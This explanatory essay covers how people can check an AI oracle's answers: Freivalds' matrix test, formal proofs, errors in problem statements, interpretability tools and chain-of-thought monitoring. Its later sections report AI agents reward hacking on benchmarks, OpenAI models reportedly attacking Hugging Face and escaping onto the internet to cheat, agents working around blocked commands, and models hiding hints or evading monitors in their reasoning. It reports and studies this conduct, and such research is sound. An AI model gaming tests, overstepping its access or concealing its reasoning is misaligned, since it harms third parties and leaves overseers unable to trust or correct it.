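Some answers come without a certificate but still take less work to check than to compute again. Suppose a user gives an oracle two matrices, *A* and *B*, each a grid of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns, and the oracle returns a third grid, *C*, as their product. Each entry of the true product combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*, which takes *n* multiplications. There are *n*² entries, so the direct method takes about *n*³ steps, or 10¹² when *n* = 10,000.

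The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test in 1977:

1. After the oracle has delivered *C*, the user tosses a coin for each of the 10,000 columns and records the results as a list *r* of 0s and 1s.
2. The user multiplies *B* by *r*, and then multiplies *A* by the result.
3. The user multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. If the two final lists differ, *C* is wrong. If they agree, *C* passes.

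Multiplying a grid by a list takes only *n*² steps. The test does this three times, for a total of about 3 × 10⁸ steps, and never multiplies *A* by *B*.

In effect, the user adds up a random selection of the columns of *C* and compares the total with what the true product would give. For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the oracle returns 51 in place of 50. If *r* is (1, 0), the test covers only the first column, so both totals are (19, 43) and the user misses the error. If *r* is (0, 1), the true total is (22, 50) and the oracle's is (22, 51), so the user catches it.

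A wrong answer has at most a one-half chance of passing a single test, however cleverly the oracle chose it. Once the coins for all the other columns have landed, the last coin decides whether a column with a wrong entry joins the total. Including that column changes the gap between the two totals, in the wrong entry's row, by exactly the size of the error, so at least one of the coin's two outcomes leaves a nonzero gap.

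With twenty independent tests, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The twenty tests take 6 × 10⁹ steps, less than 1 per cent of the number needed for direct multiplication. Recomputing twenty entries chosen at random would take even fewer steps, but if only one of the 100 million entries were wrong, the chance of finding it would be 1 in 5 million. Freivalds' test requires random choices that the oracle can't predict. If the oracle knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass the test.

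A computer-checked proof now shows that multiplying matrices takes more work than checking the product, at least for methods that never divide. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), a paper OpenAI released in November concludes that the work required by the best possible method grows roughly as *n* to the power of 9/4. The Russian news article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the exact minimum as half of *n* to the power of 9/4 multiplications or divisions, and reports that the computer-checked version covers only methods without division. The work in Freivalds' test grows only as *n*², so for large enough matrices the test takes less work than any such method. At *n* = 10,000, though, the minimum is only 5 × 10⁸ operations, not far above the number needed for one test. The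 much larger saving in the example comes from comparing the test with the direct method.

### Grading questions by their checks

Most questions have weaker checks than these. The Riemann hypothesis has no short certificate, but it has a formal proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced "full confidence" in Alpöge's 17-million-line proof the day after he published it. They could do this so quickly because they had a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules.

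People can also check some answers quickly by experiment. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* describes how Claude found a hidden symmetry in HAWK-256, a weakened test version of a method for signing digital messages. The resulting attack recovered the full secret key in 3 hours 42 minutes on one server. If the idea had been wrong, the attack would not have recovered the key. Claude also devised an attack on a cut-down version of the AES cipher that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks. That attack is only theoretical, so people have to check the reasoning instead of running it.

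| Type of check | Example | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Short certificate | What are the factors of RSA-896? | The multiplication, which anyone can repeat |
| Formal proof | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | The proof checker, and the translation of the question into its language |
| Quick experiment | How can someone recover a HAWK-256 key? | That the experiment resembles the case people care about |
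| Outcome known only years later | Will this dam stand for fifty years? | The oracle's forecast, for most of the time in which it would be useful |
| No agreed test | How much should people give up for later generations? | The oracle's view of what matters, or the user's own |

A user can often get a faster check by settling for a less relevant one. Doctors who want to know which of two cancer drugs keeps patients alive longer may have to wait ten years, but they can measure within weeks which drug shrinks tumours more. They then have to trust that shrinking tumours lengthens lives, and an oracle that searched only for drugs that shrink tumours might find one that doesn't. When a question has no agreed test, people can still ask for help with the parts that have one. For example, an oracle can't prove how much this generation owes the next, but people deciding whether to build a sea wall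 for their descendants can ask it to find arithmetic errors in the government's cost estimate.

### Splitting a large question into parts

When an answer is too big to check all at once, people may be able to check it piece by piece. Factoring offers a small example. One way to factor a number is to find two squares that differ by a multiple of it. Suppose an oracle wants to factor 1,649 and reports two facts:

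- 41² is 32 more than 1,649.
- 43² is 200 more than 1,649.

The square of 41 is 32 more than 1,649, and the square of 43 is 200 more. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². The product 41 × 43 is 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649. So 114² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649, which means 1,649 divides (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

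Lu's computation used a much more elaborate method based on the same idea. Root.cz reports that it collected 8.3 billion distinct relations, which serve the same purpose as the two facts above, and then solved a system with about 656 million rows to work out which ones to combine. Each relation is a small piece of arithmetic that someone could check without looking at the rest.

Facts that are each correct may not combine into a correct answer. For example, 41² is 32 more than 1,649 and 42² is 115 more, but these facts can't be used together to factor 1,649 because 32 × 115 is 3,680, which is not a square. In factoring, a bad combination does little harm because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right, but many large questions have no such final test.

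A city might ask an oracle for a separate traffic plan for each of its ten districts. If each plan shortens the queues in its own district by sending cars into the next one, every plan will pass its own check, but the whole city will jam. The officials will have correctly confirmed that each plan works in its own district without learning how the plans together affect the city, which is what they needed to know.

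They could do better by also checking the boundaries. Each plan would have to state how many cars it sends across each boundary and how many it can accept, and someone would confirm that the figures match. This check covers only the effects the officials thought to list. If drivers respond to the new roads by moving house, the boundary figures won't show it. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

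A formal proof includes the combining step, so the proof checker covers that step too. The checked part may still be narrower than the full result, as with OpenAI's limit on matrix multiplication. Someone who needs that limit for methods that use division has to check the remaining step in the ordinary way.

### Asking whether a solution is the best

It is usually much harder to check that a solution is the best one than to check that it works. Suppose an oracle plans a 2,000-kilometre round trip for a driver who has to visit 30 towns. The driver can confirm the length by adding up 30 distances. To confirm that no trip is shorter, he would have to rule out all the other round trips, of which there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰. The oracle may have a proof that none of them is shorter, but the driver would have to check it, and nobody knows how to make such proofs short in every case.

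Matrix multiplication shows the same difference. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) explains that Volker Strassen's method multiplies two 4-by-4 grids of numbers with 49 multiplications of single entries, and that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can write out the algebra to confirm that the newer method works, but doing so doesn't show whether 47 multiplications would be enough.

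For grids of any size, OpenAI showed in October 2026 that methods can get as close as anyone likes to an exponent of 9/4. To show that none can go lower, it needed a separate proof that covers every possible method. The argument concerns networks that check lists for repeated entries. Anyone who could multiply matrices with a lower exponent could use the method to combine many of these networks into one smaller than a known limit allows. Kasanmascheff reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of a proof that the exponent is above 2 at all. The product has *n*² entries, so the exponent cannot be below 2, but no one had been able to rule out 2 itself.

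Claims that something is impossible are hard to check for the same reason. According to The Straits Times, rumours spread in late November 2026 that an American AI lab had broken RSA-2048, which banks depend on. No lab had publicly claimed this. A lab that could break RSA-2048 quickly could prove it, without revealing its method, by factoring a number that somebody else had picked. People who thought RSA-2048 was safe had no equally simple way to prove that.

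Some problems have a short certificate that a solution is the best. If an oracle gives routes that carry 900 cars an hour from a port to a city, an engineer can add up the flows to confirm that 900 is possible. If it also names three bridges that together can carry only 900 cars an hour, and every route from the port to the city crosses one of them, then no plan can do better. Such a set of bottlenecks always exists when the network has fixed capacities, so it is reasonable to ask the oracle for one.

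When there is no such certificate, a user can ask for a solution and a limit on how much better any other could be. If the oracle proves that no round trip through the 30 towns is shorter than 1,950 kilometres, the driver knows that his 2,000-kilometre trip is at most 2.6 per cent longer than the shortest one. Proving such a limit is often much easier than proving that a trip is the shortest, and saving at most 50 kilometres would matter little to most drivers.

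## Writing the question so that it states the real problem

A check compares an answer with the question as written. If the question leaves out something the person asking cared about, a correct answer can pass the check and still be useless or harmful. The specification, or written statement of what counts as a solution, therefore needs as much care as the check.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that even "accuracy" is hard to specify. An oracle held to too strict a standard of truth will answer "undetermined" to almost everything, while one held to too loose a standard will give misleading yes-or-no answers. Suppose a town asks whether its old bridge is safe. Nobody can rule out a hidden crack, so an oracle that may state only certainties would answer "undetermined". An oracle that must pick whichever of "yes" and "no" is closer to the truth might say yes about a bridge that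 can carry any number of cars but would collapse under a convoy of lorries.

The oracle could give a probability instead, but somebody has to say which event it refers to. The town might ask for the chance that the bridge will collapse within ten years if fifty 40-tonne lorries cross it every day. To write that question, the town has to decide what it means by "safe", and it may still leave something out, such as the chance that the bridge will sag so badly that it has to close without collapsing.

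### A goal with no limits

In Bostrom's thought experiment, an agent whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's names for such failures. "Perverse instantiation" means doing what people asked in a way that has destructive consequences they did not foresee. "Infrastructure profusion" means putting most of the available resources into infrastructure.

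The goal has two faults. It sets no limit on means, so nothing counts against taking the planets apart. It also has no stopping point. An agent that has found a proof and is 99.9999 per cent sure of it might still become slightly more certain by rechecking it on more hardware, and the goal gives no weight to anything else.

The agent needs both a stopping point and a limit on the means it can use, though the limit on means matters more for safety. If people tell the agent to stop once it is 99 per cent sure, converting the solar system into computers may still be the quickest way to reach that certainty. If they confine it to one data centre but give it no stopping point, it may recheck its proof forever, which would waste electricity but leave the solar system intact.

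The 2026 proof shows that settling the hypothesis takes far less than a solar system's resources. It does not test Bostrom's argument about an agent that is free to take whatever it wants, because Claude worked with a mathematician who steered it and published the result once he had it. Understanding AI reports that Yudkowsky nonetheless saw the proof as a warning because people had named this result in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". That warning is about how capable AI has become, but whether a capable system does harm also depends on its goal and what it can reach.

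AI systems have already ignored limits that nobody built into their goals, on a much smaller scale. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. Harming others does not lower a model's test score unless somebody designs the test that way.

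### The parts of a formal statement

Mathematicians can state a problem far more exactly than a town can describe a safe bridge, but they still make mistakes in doing so. *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a mistake Loeffler made in stating the Riemann hypothesis. Lean is the language of Alpöge's proof, and Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

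The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ(*s*). The input *s* is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. When the real part is greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except *s* = 1, where it has no value. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

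Loeffler's first version in Lean said, in effect, that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. A small mistake in any part of that statement would produce a different and much easier problem.

| Part of the statement | Possible slip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of ζ | Using only the sum, which Mathlib sets to 0 where it does not converge absolutely | Easily shown false, since *s* = ¾ would count as a zero |
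| "For every complex number" | Writing "for every complex number with real part above 1" | Easily shown true, since ζ has no zeros there |
| The excluded cases | Forgetting to exclude −2 | Easily shown false, since ζ(−2) = 0 |

Loeffler's mistake was in the excluded cases. Functions in Mathlib usually return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would call the function undefined. For example, 1/0 equals 0 by convention. These are called junk values, and they are harmless as long as nobody relies on them. The library's zeta function therefore had a value at *s* = 1, but nobody had chosen that value, which resulted from a division by zero in an earlier step of the definition.

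After Loeffler announced the formal statement, the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the junk value were zero, *s* = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean would be trivially false. A delicate calculation showed that the value is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is a constant of roughly 0.577. The statement was therefore right, but only by luck. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit a mistake like this, and that mathematicians might then believe the system had settled a conjecture when it had only settled an easy statement that looked similar.

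Two formal statements can also both be sensible but differ in strength. Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing problems, asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 he conjectured that the number is at most *n* to the power of 1 + *C*/log log *n*, for some constant *C*. A Lean package listed on Reservoir proves that for every *C* there are arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed this limit, which refutes the conjecture as he stated it. According to the package's notes, this is weaker than another formal version of the result, in which the number of pairs exceeds *n* to some fixed power greater than 1. With *C* = 1, the exponent in Erdős's limit exceeds 1 by about 0.18 when *n* is 10^100, and this excess keeps shrinking towards zero as *n* grows. Either version shows that Erdős was wrong, but someone who wants to know how far he was wrong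 needs the stronger one.

### A correct proof of an easier problem

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved one version of another Erdős problem, number 124, within hours. The proof was correct, but it did not solve a harder version of the problem.

The problem starts with a few different whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. For example, the bases could be 3, 4 and 7. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, the powers of 4 are 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and the powers of 7 are 1, 7, 49 and so on. The goal is to write a number as a sum of these powers, using each power of each base at most once. Erdős asked whether this is possible for every sufficiently large whole number whenever the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they add up to exactly 1, since ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1.

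Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives both versions in Lean. In the version that Aristotle proved, the blocks from each base include 1, its zeroth power. In the harder version, they include only the *k*th power and higher ones, where *k* is a fixed whole number of at least 1. That version also requires that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. Without this condition, the bases could all be even, and then no sum of their blocks would be odd.

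The 1s make an enormous difference. Suppose someone lines up all the blocks in order of size, starting with the 1s. If no block is larger than 1 plus the total of the blocks before it, then people can build every whole number. This fact is known as Brown's criterion. To see that it applies, consider a block of size *x*. If *d*^*m* is the first power of *d* that is at least *x*, the smaller powers of *d* add up to

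1 + *d* + … + *d*^(*m*−1) = (*d*^*m* − 1)/(*d* − 1) ≥ (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So *x* is at most 1 plus the total of the smaller blocks, and the easier version follows. If the 1s are missing, the total for each base falls by 1, so with three bases the smaller blocks are guaranteed only to add up to at least *x* − 4, and the argument fails.

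Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis" and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle's proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, traced the two versions of the problem in an online discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, and the easier one from two obscure problem collections published in 1997 under Erdős's name alone. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but this can't be confirmed with Erdős, who died in 1996.

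Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed the problem as it appeared on Bloom's website, or something slightly stronger. If so, the translation into Lean and the proof were both sound. The error was made decades earlier, when somebody wrote down a question that differed from the intended one, and a proof checker cannot detect that kind of error.

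A single ambiguous word can have the same effect. The density of a set of whole numbers is its share of the numbers up to some limit, once that share settles as the limit rises. For some sets it never settles. The share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 is 11 per cent up to 999 and 56 per cent up to 1,999, and it keeps swinging between roughly those values. Mathematicians call the top of the swing the upper density and the bottom the lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent worked on problem 741, whose wording uses "density" without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the claim for exact density, where the share settles, and proved it for upper density, so someone who asked for a yes or no could have received either answer with a valid proof. The version for lower density remains open.

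That agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, which came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant, and whether problem 741 counts as resolved depends on how people interpret it.

### Passing the test without doing the task

For many questions, people specify what they want with a test, such as a set of checks that a program has to pass. A system can then pass the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* explains that models often learn to do this in training. If developers reward a model for passing a check, it can learn to pass without doing the task.

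The security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks places AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat and records how often they do. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

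Gray Swan says the target should be a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If a system cheats independently on 0.8 per cent of tasks, someone who gives it 100 tasks has a 55 per cent chance of getting at least one dishonest result. The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. For an unusual task, these figures can therefore help a user choose a system, but they don't give the chance that a particular answer is dishonest.

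*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how systems cheat. The researchers asked seven AI agents to build programs that make predictions from tables of data, and told them to get the best score on a public test. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the test. An agent could learn a general pattern or copy each source's earlier results. Copying gave a better score but would be useless for a new device. The researchers detected copying with a hidden test in which every source was new.

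The agents took such a shortcut in 57.1 per cent of runs across three kinds of task. They seldom did so by accident. In runs where both AI judges had found cheating, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88 per cent of the time. This supports Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that an AI may understand what people meant and still pursue what they wrote.

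A written rule against such shortcuts reduced the average rate of cheating only a little, from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the rule. Rogero reproduces an earlier result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 2025 METR found a rate of 80 per cent on one task with the original wording, 70 per cent when it added "Please do not reward hack", and 95 per cent when it asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. Both studies used older models than Gray Swan did, so newer systems may follow such rules better.

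### Ways to improve a question

People can catch some errors by stating the problem in more than one way. The mathematicians Gomes and Kontorovich wrote the Riemann hypothesis in Lean using a different function, η(*s*) = 1 − 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* − … If somebody proved that their version and Loeffler's are equivalent, an error in one could go unnoticed only if the other had a matching error. Loeffler and Stoll had not attempted such a proof. A restatement can also introduce errors. The new function equals (1 − 2^(1−*s*)) × ζ(*s*), and the factor in brackets has extra zeros, such as one near *s* = 1 + 9.06*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1, so simply replacing ζ with η would produce a false statement.

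Another method is to test the specification on cases with known answers. Mathlib contains a proof that ζ(2) = π²/6, so a definition that gives anything else at 2 is wrong. But the faulty definition in the table above, which uses only the sum, would pass that test because the sum converges at 2. It would fail at −1, where it gives 0 instead of −1/12. A test case is useful if a likely mistake would change the result. For problem 124, someone could have tried the even bases from 4 to 16, whose fractions add up to just over 1. Every power of an even base is even except 1, so the writer would have had to decide whether the 1s belonged in the problem, since odd numbers can't be built without them.

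A user can also invite the system to ask questions before it starts. For problem 741, it could have asked which kind of density the user meant, or answered for all three. For a task with a score, it could list the ways to score well that the user might consider cheating. The user then has to block them, since the agents in the BaitBench study often named a shortcut and took it anyway. When Prasad and colleagues had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they went, the agents cheated in 56.3 per cent of runs, compared with 55.6 per cent without that step. An oracle can ask only about the ambiguities it notices, and its choice of questions may influence what the user ends up wanting.

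Independent readers found the gap in Loeffler's statement without needing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A specification is usually far shorter than the work that satisfies it, so people can read it closely even when the answer runs to millions of lines. They also have to read the definitions behind it, since the junk value at *s* = 1 came from one of those. When Nguyễn asked whether the proof for problem 124 was a big deal, Buzzard replied that someone who cared about Erdős's problems first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. He added that somebody also had to check that the published literature did not already contain a solution.

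For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems, Bloom reviewed every statement that an AI system had translated into Lean. A checking program then accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the approved statement, with the approved definitions. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alexeev similarly wrote the final statement of Erdős problem 367 by hand to guard against AI exploits and left the formal proof to Aristotle. These measures stop a system from swapping in an easier problem, but they do not help if the approved statement is the wrong one. A reader who compares the statement with a published source will miss any mistake in the source.

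Limits on resources deal with the faults in Bostrom's example. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each system $300 and 72 hours per problem, on a machine with no network access. A system stopped when it had settled the problem or reached a limit, and the limits also restricted the means it could use. But with these limits, some questions go unanswered. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of the problems and the other four systems solved none, and we can't tell from a failure whether a larger budget would have been enough.

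A limit also has to hold when the system has a reason to get around it. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain commands that agents had used to cheat, the agents tried others. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out onto the internet. People who set a budget therefore need to write it into the question and also enforce it with hardware and accounts that the system cannot alter.

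## What can be learned by looking at the computation

Even a carefully written question may have an answer that nobody can check for years. If an oracle tells a town that its bridge will last another decade, the engineers will want to know how it reached that forecast, including whether it considered lorry traffic. They could study the arithmetic inside the network or read the text that most current models write before they answer.

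### Why having every number is not enough

The developers of a neural network have its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can record the output of every unit as the network runs. Humphreys defined opacity as not knowing the relevant elements of a process, but these developers have a complete list of the elements and still can't tell what most of them do.

One difficulty is the number of steps. A model that uses 100 billion weights does about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce a single token, which would take a person more than 6,000 years at one per second. A computer can print out the whole calculation, but the printout wouldn't show what the numbers stand for.

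The numbers are hard to interpret because networks spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Suppose a network must represent three concepts with two units. It can use the patterns (1, 0) for "dog", (−0.5, 0.87) for "bridge" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "French", like three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. If the first unit is at −0.5, the concept could be "bridge" or "French", and only the second unit's value distinguishes them. This works as long as the concepts rarely come up together. For a French bridge, the two patterns would add up to (−1, 0), which matches none of the three. A real model has thousands of units in each layer, which leaves room for millions of patterns that barely interfere with each other.

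Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue in an article for Warwick Business School that this spread-out structure makes networks both powerful and hard to inspect. If they are right, developers can't simply build an equally capable network with one labelled unit for each concept.

### What interpretability tools recover

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. A common method is to train a second network to rewrite the activity of many units as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a version of Claude, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers artificially increased the feature's activity, the model generated text claiming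 to be the bridge. The dictionary left up to 35 per cent of the variation in those units' activity unexplained.

A list of features shows what a model represents but not how it reaches an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how features influence each other along the way. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas, which led to the answer Austin. To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

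When the same model added 36 and 59, it followed two paths at once. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other worked out that the total ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums for itself.

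This kind of tracing often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of a smaller model with a readable substitute, and the result chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Anthropic also reported that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. These figures are from early 2025, and the tools may have improved since, but at three hours for every fifty tokens, one person would need nearly 900,000 years of continuous work to trace OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search.

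The tools are better suited to narrow questions than to giving a full account of a decision. A bank that wants to know whether a model used an applicant's postcode can look for a feature that represents the postcode, turn it down and see whether the decision changes. If the decision changes, the bank has good evidence that the postcode mattered. If it doesn't, the model may still have used the postcode through something the dictionary missed.

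### Written reasoning as evidence

Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 only after it had answered, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning models write text called a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can affect what follows. If a model writes down an intermediate result and then uses it, a reader can see part of the actual calculation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. How much it changed depended heavily on the task.

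Anthropic tested whether this text mentions what influenced an answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint that pointed to a different option. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another looked like leaked code from the program that would grade the test.
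3. If the model switched to the hinted option, they counted the hint as the cause, with a correction for switches that would have happened by chance.
4. They checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The reasoning was usually longer when it left the hint out, so length was not evidence of completeness. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. According to Young, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) adds that they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answers instead.

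At these rates, a reader can conclude little when an explanation doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose a model uses a leaked answer on 20 questions out of 100 and mentions it on a quarter of those. Then 95 explanations don't mention a leaked answer, but the model used one in 15 of them. Seeing no mention therefore lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent. If the model mentioned 90 per cent of the leaked answers it used, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent.

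Some models come close to that higher rate. Young put 498 questions to 12 models whose weights are public, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. The rate at which models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to mention that they were sticking to an answer they had supposedly given before. A keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses most of them.

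Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiment in 2026 on thirty models and could not reproduce Anthropic's original results for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported, and it mentioned them more often. Part of the difference may come from the AI model used to judge whether a text mentions and relies on a hint. When Redwood used an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 came close to Anthropic's figure.

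It is also unclear whether leaving out a hint always makes the reasoning misleading. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A student who hears that the answer is B may look harder for arguments for B and find a good one. If she writes down that argument, she shows what convinced her but omits the hint that made her look for it. For some models, other tests rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful, according to Exame. Zaman and Srivastava studied small models, with no more than 8 billion weights.

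Redwood's results fit this account. When they followed a hint, all thirty models were more likely to mention and rely on it in their reasoning if it was wrong than if it was correct. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or about 21 points counting mentions alone. A correct hint leads to an answer with real arguments in its favour, so the model can rely on those instead. The 34-point gap shrank to 19 points when Redwood left out questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. A sound argument is enough to show that an answer is right, whatever prompted it, but the hint's absence from the reasoning matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model cheats.

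Chater and Myers point out that people also invent reasons for what they do, and that others cope by questioning them. They suggest treating AI systems the same way, by asking what would change if an assumption were different and looking for contradictions between answers. This can expose a careless explanation, but they accept that a capable system could pass every such check and still be unreliable or deceptive.

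### Reasoning that is getting harder to read

A model can do a good deal of reasoning without writing any of it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how much. The experimenters told each model to give its final answer immediately, with no planning or working, and estimated how long a person would need for tasks that the model could do half the time. The figure was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably between 15 and 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

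That estimate is rough. Astra got at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so too few of the problems were hard enough for it. Fitting a curve to the short-answer results alone gave 2.5 hours. The experimenters then added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. The improvement is easier to see in individual results. Without written working, Astra solved 78 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-5.5, but it solved only 31 per cent of the sudokus.

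The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads the system's actions, its written reasoning, or both. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores this by multiplying the share of bad runs that a monitor flags by the share of good runs that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of bad runs and clears 95 per cent of good ones scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores 0. The study found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, that reading their reasoning worked better than watching only their actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

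In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

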